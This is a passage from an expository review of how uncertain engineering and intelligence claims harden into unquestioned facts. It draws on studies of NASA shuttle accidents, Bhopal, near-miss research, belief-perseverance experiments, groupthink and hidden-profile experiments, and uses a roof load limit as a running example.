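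Politicians then removed more of the doubt. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, found that administration officials had dropped the caveats and probabilities in the intelligence assessments from their public statements. It called this a misrepresentation that went far beyond the intelligence failures. The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the analysts to exaggerate. These findings can both be right, because the first concerns officials and the second concerns analysts. A statement may lack a "probably" because someone deleted it to win an argument or because someone forgot that it belonged there. The finished text looks the same in both cases, so investigators need drafts and testimony to tell which happened.

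### How claims lose their qualifiers

Doubt can also disappear among colleagues of equal rank who all have access to the evidence. In the 1970s Bruno Latour spent two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California that studied hormones from the brain. He and the sociologist Steve Woolgar described in *Laboratory Life* (1979) how scientists' claims change as other scientists take them up. They distinguished five types of statement, and the roof limit could pass through all of them:

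| Type | Kind of statement | The roof limit in this form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture | "The roof might hold 4 kilonewtons" |
| 2 | A claim with a remark on its evidence | "The roof probably holds 4, but nobody has surveyed it" |
| 3 | A claim with a reference to its source | "According to the lead engineer, the roof holds 4" |
| 4 | A plain assertion | "The roof holds 4" |
| 5 | A premise that nobody states | "The new unit is light enough" |

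Latour and Woolgar called the extra phrases "modalities", which are roughly qualifiers. A colleague who repeats the claim without its modality moves it down the table, towards fact, while one who writes that the lead engineer "claims" the roof holds 4 moves it back up. The status of a claim depends on how later writers use it, so no single person decides it. Once a claim reaches the fifth type, people mention it only if an outsider asks.

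Their main example was TRF, a substance the brain uses to help control the thyroid gland. Rival laboratories spent years purifying tiny amounts of it from animal brains, and in 1969 they established that it was a chain of three amino acids. Other scientists could then use TRF as a tool to study different questions, without mentioning the earlier doubts or even knowing about them.

The qualifiers on TRF disappeared after chemists had synthesized the substance and compared it with the natural one, so their loss mostly reflected learning. The roof team lost its qualifier because a table had no column for remarks. The five types do not distinguish between these cases, partly because Latour and Woolgar deliberately avoided explaining a claim's success by its truth. That may suit a sociologist of science, but an engineer cannot work that way, because whether the roof holds does not depend on how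 anyone words the limit. The five types help show how people treat a claim, but whether that treatment is justified depends on what people tested before they dropped the qualifiers.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, was interested in who trusts a technology most. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he called it an oversimplification to expect a technology's makers to have the most confidence in it and people who know nothing about it to be afraid of it.

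In MacKenzie's account, the people who make a technology have some doubts about it because they know which of their figures came from good tests and which from judgment calls. Users doubt it least, because they are committed to the technology, rely on it, and receive the figures through official channels without having seen the judgment calls. Outsiders who distrust the organization or prefer a rival technology doubt it most. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology therefore starts fairly high, dips in the middle and rises again, which is why MacKenzie called it a trough.

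Nobody could test missiles under wartime conditions. The United States fired many of its test missiles from California towards the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Somebody had to judge how far results from one route applied to the other. A reading group's post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), recounts how Barry Goldwater made doubts about missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. Goldwater favoured bombers, so unlike the missiles' supporters, he had a motive to look for weaknesses.

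Columbia's last flight fits the pattern in one respect. The engineers who used the Crater formula had doubts about it, but those doubts did not reach the managers.

MacKenzie presented his graph as schematic and drew it from several case studies, without measuring anyone's confidence. Myanna Lahsen (2005), an anthropologist, compared it with what she saw and heard among climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. The modellers build general circulation models, which simulate the climate on computers. Lahsen found it hard to separate makers from users, because people at many sites contribute to these models. Someone who writes the code for clouds, for example, may rely on other people's code for the oceans, and would then belong at two points on the graph.

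Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their models' shortcomings. One plausible reason is that people who have worked on a model for years have a stake in it, whereas a meteorologist who compares it with weather records regularly sees its errors. Her study covers one field and does not show how often a model's makers are more confident in it than its users.

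There was a similar exception at NASA. Feynman collected estimates of how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail, and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, was far more optimistic than engineers at its customer, Marshall. If MacKenzie's pattern held everywhere, Rocketdyne should have been more doubtful. Perhaps commercial interest outweighed what its engineers knew, or perhaps they gave an outsider a more optimistic figure than they believed. But making a technology does not reliably lead people to doubt it. Seeing it fail may matter more, as it did for Boisjoly, who found the blackened grease between the O-rings himself.

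### Sensemaking and public commitment

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, argued in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988) that people often act first and work out afterwards what their action meant. Almost any explanation will satisfy them if they acted in private and can undo what they did, but they look for a strong justification when the action was public, voluntary and hard to reverse, because more is at stake. They then tend to notice what fits the justification and to act in ways that confirm it. In time the justification becomes an assumption they take for granted, and it is among the last things they suspect when something goes wrong. For example, operators who have announced that a gauge is broken will be slow to consider in a crisis that it may be working.

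Weick's main case was the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate gas killed thousands of people in December 1984. The plant's managers had kept their production of the chemical secret, and justified this partly as a way to avoid unnecessary alarm. When the gas escaped, staff turned the warning siren off after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been leaking for 90 minutes. The managers had also announced that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a 1982 report. Weick thought they took safety for granted from then on, which made it easier to save electricity by disconnecting the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool.

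Weick took these facts from other writers, and they allow simpler explanations. For example, the managers may have understood the danger of disconnecting the refrigeration but preferred the savings. Weick also saw limits to the mechanism, writing that people seldom become completely closed to new information because their preconceptions are usually weak, their actions new and their memories flawed. A firm justification can even help in a crisis by giving people enough structure to get their bearings and then form a more accurate view.

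In his 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick extended the idea to ordinary work. He argued that people build an account of events from a few cues and keep it as long as it is plausible enough for them to carry on, even if it is inaccurate. Some of the Iraq analysts seem to have done this. After UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they visited a vaccine institute that the analysts had identified in the Estimate as a biological weapons site, and found no evidence of weapons work. Analysts discounted the result because they thought the inspectors were too inexperienced to see through Iraqi deception.

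Weick later analysed Columbia's last flight, starting from the blurred film of the debris strike. He argued that people who coordinate their work need to put what they see into shared categories, and that they lose some detail each time they do. On Columbia, a blur on film became a foam strike, then a tile problem, and finally a maintenance issue. The category also influenced whom people asked. Managers who thought they had a tile problem turned to Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert.

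Weick compared the mission with the habits of organizations that run dangerous systems and have few accidents. Their staff watch for small failures, distrust simple labels, focus on current operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the people with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank. He thought the mission's managers fell short. For example, they asked engineers for proof of danger, and Linda Ham was already thinking about the next flight, STS-114.

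Weick's 1988 article suggests another reason managers refused the pictures. He argued that people notice the threats they think they can do something about. If so, Ham's belief that there was "not much we can do" about any damage could have made her less likely to see the strike as a threat.

Dunbar and Garud argue in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning* that the foam strike was hard to categorize during the flight because people at NASA were judging it by two criteria, safety and the schedule. If they are right, people kept some of their doubts, but NASA had no agreed way to classify them.

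Ham's conduct only partly fits Weick's theory of commitment. She criticized the reasoning of the STS-113 review during Columbia's flight, even though she had stayed silent at the review itself. Silence, however, is a weaker commitment than the public announcements Weick had in mind. She then applied her criticism to the next mission rather than the one in orbit, which is closer to what Weick would have expected.

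### How to tell the theories apart

An investigator who knows how an accident ended can usually find a summary that left something out and a manager who had taken a position, so almost any accident can seem to support several of these theories at once. They differ more clearly in what they lead one to expect from ordinary projects:

| Theory | What one should find if it is right | What would count against it |
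|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty absorption | Doubt drops most where someone summarizes for readers who cannot see the evidence | Readers with the full evidence are as certain as those who saw only the summary |
| Loss of qualifiers | Claims become flatter each time someone reuses them, even among equals who have read the original | Qualifiers survive repeated use, or disappear only after new tests |
| Certainty trough | Committed users are surer than both makers and opponents | Makers are regularly as sure as users, or surer |
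| Sensemaking | Of two people with the same job and evidence, the one who publicly backed an account notices contrary signs later | People who took a public position notice contrary signs as early as colleagues who did not |

The roof could serve as a small test. One newcomer gets only the table of loads, and another also gets the lead engineer's notes, which include the words "assumption, survey to follow". If only the second asks for the survey, the first was misled by what the table left out, and the team could prevent the mistake by keeping the notes with the table. If both trust the figure, better records will not be enough, and the team would need to find out whether the second newcomer missed the remark or read it and assumed that such a widely used figure must be right.

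Commitment is harder to test because people who back an account in public may have believed it more strongly to begin with. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to defend it, or at least record their confidence beforehand. Weick suggested a simpler start: look for people who are "on record" as making irreversible claims about a technology or the people who run it. He expected those claims to have received less scrutiny than others. An organization could search its minutes for such claims without waiting for an accident.

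## Experiments on how acting on an assumption raises confidence in it

Since the 1970s, psychologists have randomly assigned people to imagine, explain or pass on a claim, and then measured how strongly they believed it. Random assignment prevents prior beliefs from explaining a difference between the groups, so each experiment can test one step by which an accepted premise might turn into a belief. Most participants were students, and most of the claims were about fictional people or future events. Other researchers have studied how people judge near misses, in some cases using NASA staff or airline records.

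### Treating a claim as true

Hirt and Markman (1995) describe a 1977 experiment in which Lee Ross and three colleagues gave people case histories and asked them to explain a hypothetical event in the later life of the person described. Explaining the event made it seem more likely. Suppose a reader has to explain why a shy clerk later ran for office. She finds in his history that he once organized a petition, and she still has the petition in mind when she estimates how likely he was to run.

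John Carroll suspected that people would think an event more likely after imagining it, even without explaining it, because it would then come to mind more easily. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

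In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in how many wins and losses they predicted. Teams earn bowl invitations by winning games, so this inconsistency suggests that the effect is fragile or does not spread to every related judgment. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and their predictions matched those of students who had only imagined it.

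In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Derek Koehler (1991) reviewed the research on explaining and imagining. He argued that in both tasks, people temporarily assume that a hypothesis is true and check how well it accounts for what they know. While doing so, they frame the problem around the hypothesis, weigh evidence in light of it, search for information that bears on it, and pay less attention to other possibilities. Koehler concluded that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

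This is close to saying that acceptance, in Cohen's sense, produces belief. An engineer might design a platform on the assumption that the roof can hold 4 kilonewtons, and check whether the load is within that limit. When she sees thick beams on an old drawing, she takes them as a sign that the limit is right. She has no reason to ask whether the drawing would look the same if the roof held only 3 kilonewtons, so by the end of the week the limit may seem better supported, though she has learned almost nothing about it.

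If Koehler is right, people can become more confident in an assumption without wanting it to be true, so this could happen with pessimistic assumptions as well as convenient ones. Carroll chose which outcome his students imagined, so the difference between the groups did not depend on what they hoped for. Similarly, Bratman's builder plans his finances as if every bill will be as high as possible, and he should come to think high bills are more likely, although he would much prefer low ones.

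Koehler's conclusion still goes further than the evidence supports. When Carroll's students treated a good season as true, their forecast of the team's record did not change. They also had no practical reason to remember that they were only imagining, whereas the lead engineer wrote "assumption, survey to follow" next to her figure, and a written reminder like that might weaken the effect. However, the students had just followed an instruction to imagine an outcome, and knowing that did not fully protect them from the effect.

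Planning can also inflate confidence in what follows from an assumption. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) argue that people overestimate how likely an outcome is when a question names both the outcome and a condition for it. An engineer asked "If the roof holds 4 kilonewtons, how likely are we to finish by June?" could give too optimistic an answer even if their confidence in the roof did not change.

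### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all women, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. The researchers then explained that the scores were invented. Participants understood this, but those who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than those who had received low scores did.

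Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether the same would happen with a general theory about the world. They gave Stanford undergraduates the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each file included the man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious choice. The successful firefighter preferred risk in the files given to half the students and caution in the files given to the rest. The students wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the researchers had made up the information, had chosen at random which pattern each student saw, and did not know the true relationship.

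Seventy students took part in this first experiment, including ten who saw no files and just gave their opinion. On five new dilemmas, these ten expected good firefighters to choose the risky option 19 percentage points more often than bad ones. Students who had read files and then learned that the files were fictitious should have given roughly the same answer, but those who had read about a successful risk-taker expected good firefighters to choose the risky option 32 points more often, and those who had read about a successful cautious man expected them to choose it 6 points less often. The two groups were 37 points apart, compared with 53 among students who never learned that the files were fictitious.

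In a second experiment, the researchers split 60 students into six groups of ten and varied whether students had to write an explanation. The table shows the difference between the average answers of students who saw the risky pattern and those who saw the cautious one. The last row, calculated from the test statistics that Anderson and colleagues published, gives this difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much students in the same group differed from one another.

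| Measure | Still trusted the files, wrote no explanation | Wrote an explanation, then learned the files were fictitious | Wrote no explanation, then learned the files were fictitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices expected of good minus bad firefighters, in percentage points | 111 | 74 | 54 |
| The same for five new dilemmas | 81 | 68 | 36 |
| Predictions for four new trainees, on a scale from −4 to 4 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
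| All three combined, in standard deviations | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

On the combined measure, about 40 per cent of the distance remained among students who had explained nothing, and about 75 per cent among those who had written an explanation. If explaining made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in a hundred such experiments. These effects are very large, but their exact sizes are uncertain because each group had only ten students. The results were less consistent on single measures. Explaining made no statistically clear difference to the first measure, and the beliefs about new trainees did not clearly survive among students who had explained nothing.

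Nobody in the second experiment both wrote an explanation and went on trusting the files, so the experiment also doesn't show whether writing made the belief harder to remove or made it stronger to begin with. If the belief started out stronger, the same reduction would have left more of it. Either effect would help turn a working assumption into an unquestioned belief.

In the first experiment, some students wrote a general reason, such as that a firefighter must brave danger to save lives, while others only restated that the better firefighter had made riskier choices. Beliefs survived better among students who had given a general reason. The second experiment found a correlation in the same direction, but it was too weak to count as evidence by itself. This pattern may be because a general reason does not depend on the two files, so it still seems true after the files are discredited.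 Similarly, an engineer who has explained the roof limit by the building's thick beams may keep trusting the limit after learning that the load figure came from a different building.

Anderson and colleagues point out that keeping the belief need not always be irrational, because a false report can remind someone of a real cause she had overlooked. But they led one group towards risk as easily as they led the other towards caution, and the two groups could not both be right.

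The students could accurately repeat what they had learned about the files, but they thought it irrelevant to the true relationship. One student who had seen the risky pattern warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". If the roof team's newcomer reacts as these students did, she can read the remark about the missing survey, remember it, and still trust the figure because she can think of a good reason for it.

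### Telling an audience what it wants to hear

An engineer who briefs a manager often knows which answer the manager would prefer. In 1978, E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes studied how adjusting a message to its audience affects the speaker. As Kopietz and colleagues (2010) describe the procedure, participants read an essay about a man and then described him to somebody who either liked or disliked him. They made the description kinder or harsher to suit the listener, and later remembered the man in a way that fitted their description. Psychologists call this the "saying-is-believing" effect.

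Higgins and Rholes also had participants who expected to describe the man but never did. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) later reported that the effect disappeared in this group. Knowing the listener's opinion was therefore not enough to change what people remembered, and they had to put the adjusted version into words. An engineer who knows her manager wants to go ahead may remember a test accurately until she prepares the slide that makes it sound better.

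The memory bias also depends on the audience. In the experiments in *Shared reality in intergroup communication*, Germans wrote descriptions of a person for a Turkish audience. The bias appeared when the person was also Turkish, which made the audience more of an authority on him. It also appeared when the audience was three Turks who all agreed. If this carries over to work, engineers should be more prone to this bias when they brief respected experts who agree with one another than when they answer a journalist.

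Karl Weick expected people to become attached to statements that are public and hard to take back. The participants in these experiments changed their memories after giving a short description that did not commit them to anything, so strong commitment does not seem necessary. But they were remembering a person, whereas an engineer can check a test result in a file. Engineers also speak to several audiences, and may confide a worry to a colleague but reassure a director. According to Pinelli and colleagues (2022), very few studies have looked at people who describe the same subject to more than one audience.

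### Lucky escapes

In the experiments so far, participants got no feedback on whether their assumption was safe. Engineers do get feedback, but much of it is only that nothing went wrong. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University began their research with the foam that struck the space shuttle on flight after flight. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argued that people find it hard to learn from a near miss because they count it as a success.

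In the first experiment, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that only luck had saved. Students, NASA employees and contractors all rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed lower. If real supervisors judge the same way, a manager who takes a risk and gets lucky will have about the same chance of promotion as one whose project was sound. The organization then has little reason to ask how close it came to disaster.

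The NASA participants make this result harder to dismiss as students' inexperience. However, it concerns the manager's reputation, and a person could admire a manager while still worrying about his spacecraft. In another experiment, which dealt with the danger itself, students planned the daily operation of a vehicle in a computer simulation. Their payoffs depended on their performance, and they could look up estimates of damage to the vehicle's wheels. All of them read data on earlier failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only some of them an extra paragraph about near misses, and those students made riskier choices.

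Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. On their account, someone can know the official probability of damage and still feel safer because earlier trips ended well. This change would be hard to find in an organization's files because the number in the hazard analysis stays the same.

Feeling safer after an escape can sometimes be reasonable. In an invented example, an official estimate gives a storm a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels, and the vehicle has already driven through three storms unharmed. The chance of three escapes is about 22 per cent (0.6³) if the estimate is right, but 73 per cent (0.9³) if the true risk is only 10 per cent, so the escapes are fair evidence that the estimate is too high. They would be almost no evidence about a rare danger, as with the shuttle's safe returns before Challenger. Near misses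 therefore mislead most when the danger is rare but severe, which is when engineers have few other results to go by.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, defined near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes disasters that someone prevented by a heroic last-minute effort. They used stories about a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) underestimated the next danger and made riskier decisions. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) were more willing to take precautions.

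The same event can often be described both ways. If a cooling unit shifts on a factory roof and a beam holds it, one engineer might report that the beam did its job, and another that the unit stopped a few inches from a skylight over the canteen. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace health and safety specialists, treats the two kinds of near miss as two ways of seeing an event. It calls the research "unequivocal" in showing that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming. That is too strong as a general rule, because the 2012 experiments showed that people's reactions depend on what they notice about the event.

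People also differ in how they interpret near misses. For the study *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, 298 people recruited online answered a questionnaire about their interpretations. Answers to its final ten questions helped predict how each person would respond to a new story about a disaster that almost happened. Two engineers can therefore draw opposite lessons from the same incident report, even if neither has missed a fact.

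Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. Dolan (2019), writing for the news site PsyPost, describes research with pilots on outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. The results indicated that pilots could be drawing the wrong lessons from close calls, partly because decisions looked better when the flight ended well.

### Near misses at airlines and on unmanned missions

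In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) examined whether real organizations show the same pattern. They studied American commercial airlines, where fatal accidents had become so rare that companies could no longer learn much from them alone. Airlines improved after their own and other companies' accidents, but after near misses they improved only when the signs of serious danger were obvious.

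Airlines are a demanding test of the idea because, as Madsen told The Daily Universe, they pay more attention to near misses "than any other industry in the world" (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). He worried that events people consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

Some of those events may have been benign. According to Georgetown University, the study drew on an official definition of an incident that covers any occurrence, other than an accident, that affected or could have affected flight safety. That includes much more than disasters prevented only by luck, so an airline that changes nothing after a minor incident may have judged it correctly. The study shows where airlines improved, but it could not show what their engineers believed, or whether they had looked into the minor incidents and found nothing wrong.

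In separate research, Madsen examined anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA flights to see when staff recognized near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that staff were more likely to report a near miss when NASA put safety ahead of other goals and when the project seemed more important. The emphasis on safety did not vary at random, so something else, such as a staff shortage, could have reduced both that emphasis and the number of reports. If less emphasis on safety does reduce reporting, managers of an organization under pressure will see a reassuringly short list of problems just when it is taking more risks.

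### From a short session to years of work

An experiment in this field typically takes one sitting, or asks people to react to a story. The roof limit hardened over two years, and NASA flew with eroding O-rings for more than four. Over such periods staff change and people win promotion for projects that depend on the assumption, whereas no participant in these experiments had a career that depended on the answer. The results support separate links in the process:

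| Link in the process | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a claim makes it seem likelier | Carroll; Koehler's review | Engineers who plan with a premise they have labelled as unproved |
| A general explanation keeps a belief alive without its evidence | Anderson and colleagues | Technical beliefs, months or years later |
| Adjusting a message changes what the speaker remembers | Higgins and Rholes; *Shared reality in intergroup communication* | Test results, which the speaker can look up |
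| A lucky escape makes a hazard seem smaller | Dillon and Tinsley; Tinsley and colleagues | The same engineers' estimates before and after real incidents |
| Organizations improve little after near misses without obvious danger | Madsen and colleagues | What the staff believed, and whether they were wrong |

The evidence is strongest for the second link, because Anderson and colleagues knew that the belief had no support left. It is weaker for the first link, although that link is closest to the change from acceptance to belief. None of the experiments tracked the loss of a qualifier from a document, so the case for that step still rests on accident records and organization theory.

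A small effect also can't simply be multiplied by the number of working days in two years. When a student imagines something in one session, the effect may fade by the next morning. An engineer has to reason from the same premise at every design review, which could renew the effect each time, but measurements and colleagues could also correct her.

A company could test at modest cost whether acting on an assumption raises confidence in it. When a project starts, its engineers would each write down how likely they think ten of its working assumptions are to be true. The company would randomly assign engineers to design from different assumptions, ask everyone again every six months, and log the tests and measurements they had all seen. Suppose one assumption is a roof's load limit, and some of the engineers use it to design a platform. If nobody surveys the roof for two years, and these engineers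 go from 60 to 85 per cent sure of the limit while colleagues on other work stay at 60, using the assumption would have raised their confidence by 25 points without new evidence.

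## Studies of groupthink and of information that groups fail to share

Engineers usually settle important questions in meetings, where other people's reactions affect what they say. Groupthink is the best-known account of how a meeting can go wrong, and several writers have applied it to Challenger. Psychologists have also studied how group members tend to discuss what they all already know and leave out what only one of them knows. The evidence for this second problem is stronger, and the problem is more relevant to how a qualifier gets lost.

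### Janis's model

Irving Janis developed his model of groupthink in the early 1970s from four American policy failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two decisions he thought the government had made well, the Marshall Plan and its handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that in the failures, group members' "strivings for unanimity" had overridden their motivation to assess the alternatives realistically.

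Janis arranged his model as a chain. Certain preconditions make a group seek agreement, this produces eight symptoms, and the symptoms lead to defects in the decision that make success unlikely. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the parts:

| Stage | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Cohesion; isolation from outsiders; a leader who pushes a preferred answer; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and views; an outside threat with little hope of a better answer than the leader's; low self-esteem after failures or in the face of a very hard or morally troubling choice |
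| Symptoms | A sense of being invulnerable; belief in the group's own morality; shared rationalizations; stereotypes of opponents; self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information |
| Defects | Too few alternatives; too few objectives; no second look at the preferred choice; no second look at rejected ones; a poor search for information; bias in using it; no contingency plan |

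Janis considered cohesion, the bond that holds members together, the only necessary precondition for groupthink, but not a sufficient one. Suppose a close-knit design team has just lost a contract, and its manager opens a meeting by naming the solution he wants. An engineer keeps her doubt to herself, her colleagues take her silence for agreement, and nobody asks what the team will do if the solution fails.

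### Groupthink readings of Challenger

In *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) counted evidence for and against groupthink instead of writing the usual narrative. They marked every statement in the Rogers Commission's report that bore on one of Janis's preconditions, symptoms or defects, scoring it as positive if it indicated that the element was present and negative if it indicated that the element was absent. Of the 88 statements they scored, about twice as many were positive as negative. The share of positive statements rose during the 24 hours before launch and then stayed high, which they took as support for groupthink.

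As Aldag and Fuller pointed out, the count has no comparison group. Nobody coded the records of a successful launch, so the two-to-one ratio could be normal for any large technical decision. The rise before launch may only show people converging on an answer, as they must before any deadline. Esser and Lindoerfer also found no statements about the group's cohesion, although that was Janis's central condition.

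Moorhead, Ference and Neck reached the same conclusion in 1991 in a short narrative analysis based on the same report. They identified cohesion, isolation and a leader who promoted a preferred answer, along with all eight symptoms and five of the seven defects. They proposed that time pressure and leadership style affect whether a group with these characteristics develops the symptoms. But in a 1995 case study, James Esser found only five of the eight symptoms and all seven defects. The two analyses disagree about three symptoms and two defects in the same accident, even though both relied mainly on the same document. For example, only Esser found that the group had failed to consider the risks. If Janis's categories are this open to interpretation, an analyst who expects groupthink can probably find it.

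Diane Vaughan rejected groupthink as an explanation for the Challenger launch decision. In her account, the decision followed from years of shared technical judgments, not from the group dynamics of one evening. The engineers also disagreed openly that night, and the contractor's and customer's staff, linked only by telephone, were hardly a close-knit group.

Her objection is strong, but it does not explain why Thiokol reversed its recommendation within one evening, when the history of technical judgments had not changed. Pressure from a customer and a senior manager is the obvious explanation. Janis's list includes "pressure on dissenters", but a customer can pressure a contractor without a cohesive group.

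### Laboratory tests

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies of groupthink. In one, published in 1977, Flowers asked teams of undergraduates to decide what a school should do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to encourage discussion and others to press for their own answer. Teams with encouraging leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members were friends made no difference.

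Later experiments gave little more support to Janis's view that cohesion promotes groupthink. In 1985 Leana found that members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis expected. In 1992 Turner and colleagues told some groups that they would be filmed, and that trainers would show the film to classes if the group did badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis would have predicted, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor a threat. Esser also describes a 1994 analysis in which Mullen and colleagues combined nine experiments and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. They did find hints that cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are bound by liking rather than by commitment to the task.

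The evidence on leadership is more consistent. In four of the studies, groups with directive or power-seeking leaders discussed fewer facts or fewer solutions. In Leana's study, groups had to decide the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Groups whose leaders stated a preference early tended to adopt it, but their members privately agreed with their group's decision less than members of other groups did, which suggests that the leaders had gained acceptance without belief.

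McCauley (1989) reread Janis's cases and classified six decisions as groupthink. He split the missile crisis into two decisions and included the first because he thought it had been hasty. In the decisions on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some members agreed publicly but still had private doubts. In the other four, he thought the members had come to believe what the group decided. A member who has only complied can raise the doubt again when the pressure is off, so a decision made by compliance should be easier to reopen than one that everybody believes in.

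Researchers have struggled to measure the symptoms of groupthink. Richardson (1994) gave 284 people a commercial questionnaire with five questions on each symptom. Statisticians measure how consistently people answer such related questions with a coefficient that normally runs from 0 to 1, and often look for about 0.7. For the separate symptoms it ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, so answers to the questions about self-censorship, for example, were only weakly related. Esser suggested that the questionnaires may be bad or that the eight symptoms may not be distinct.

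### How much of the model is left

Aldag and Fuller concluded that nobody had tested the whole groupthink model and that no study's results were all consistent with it. They were wary even of the findings on leadership. When a leader pushes one answer and closes the discussion, the group will, almost by definition, consider few alternatives, so the experiments partly confirm a truism. Aldag and Fuller also objected that most of the supporting evidence came from fiascos studied in hindsight.

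Comparing good decisions with bad ones gives the groupthink model little support. Cohesion and an outside threat were present in all eight decisions McCauley examined, so they do not distinguish the good decisions from the bad. He also looked for six other preconditions, and counted 21 of a possible 36 in the six groupthink decisions (58 per cent) and 5 of a possible 12 in the two good ones (42 per cent). Without Watergate, where he found all six, the groupthink figure falls to 50 per cent. With so few decisions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

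One defence of groupthink, favoured by Esser, treats it as a syndrome, so a case qualifies if it has enough of the features. Aldag and Fuller reply that some features, such as confidence in the decision and pressure to reach agreement, occur in most groups and can be useful. Janis himself wanted a stricter test. He wrote in 1989 that an investigator should find practically all the symptoms, along with the preconditions and the defects.

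According to Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, Robert Baron argued in 2005 that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis supposed. Baron accepted that Janis had described something real, but thought it needed few of Janis's preconditions. It was enough for the group to have a recognizable norm or leaning, and for its members to identify with the group and doubt their own ability to settle the question. Many ordinary design reviews would meet these conditions. But if the symptoms are that common, finding them before an accident is only weak evidence that groupthink caused it.

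Part of the problem is a lack of research. Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, reports fewer than two dozen studies of the phenomenon between 1972 and 1998, and Rose wrote in 2011 that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. It is fair to conclude that directive leaders narrow discussion, but the evidence for the rest of Janis's causal chain is weak.

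### What only one member knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment in which groups chose badly even though they had no threat, domineering leader or reason to fear disagreement. Each group of four students had to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best choice for anyone who knew all the points.

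In some groups, every member read all of this. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member. One version of these partial descriptions made B look best to everyone, and another made B look best to half the group and C to the other half. Each group still had all the information between them and could have put it together by talking. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The researchers had warned everyone that other members might know things they did not.

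| What members read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Members who preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 15 of 18 |
| Partial descriptions that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 5 of 21 |
| Partial descriptions that split members between B and C | 21% | 17% | 2 of 17 |

Overall, 83 per cent of the fully informed groups chose A, against 18 per cent of the partly informed groups. Discussion should have moved the partly informed groups towards A, but it moved them slightly away. The seven that chose A all happened to include at least two members who had preferred him from the start. After the discussion, members of the partly informed groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before. Most of them had read those points beforehand, so they had spent the meeting reminding one another of what they already knew.

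Stasser and Titus gave two reasons. People mention facts that favour the option they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances of coming up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, then:

chance that a fact known to one member comes up: 30%

chance that a fact known to all four comes up: 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

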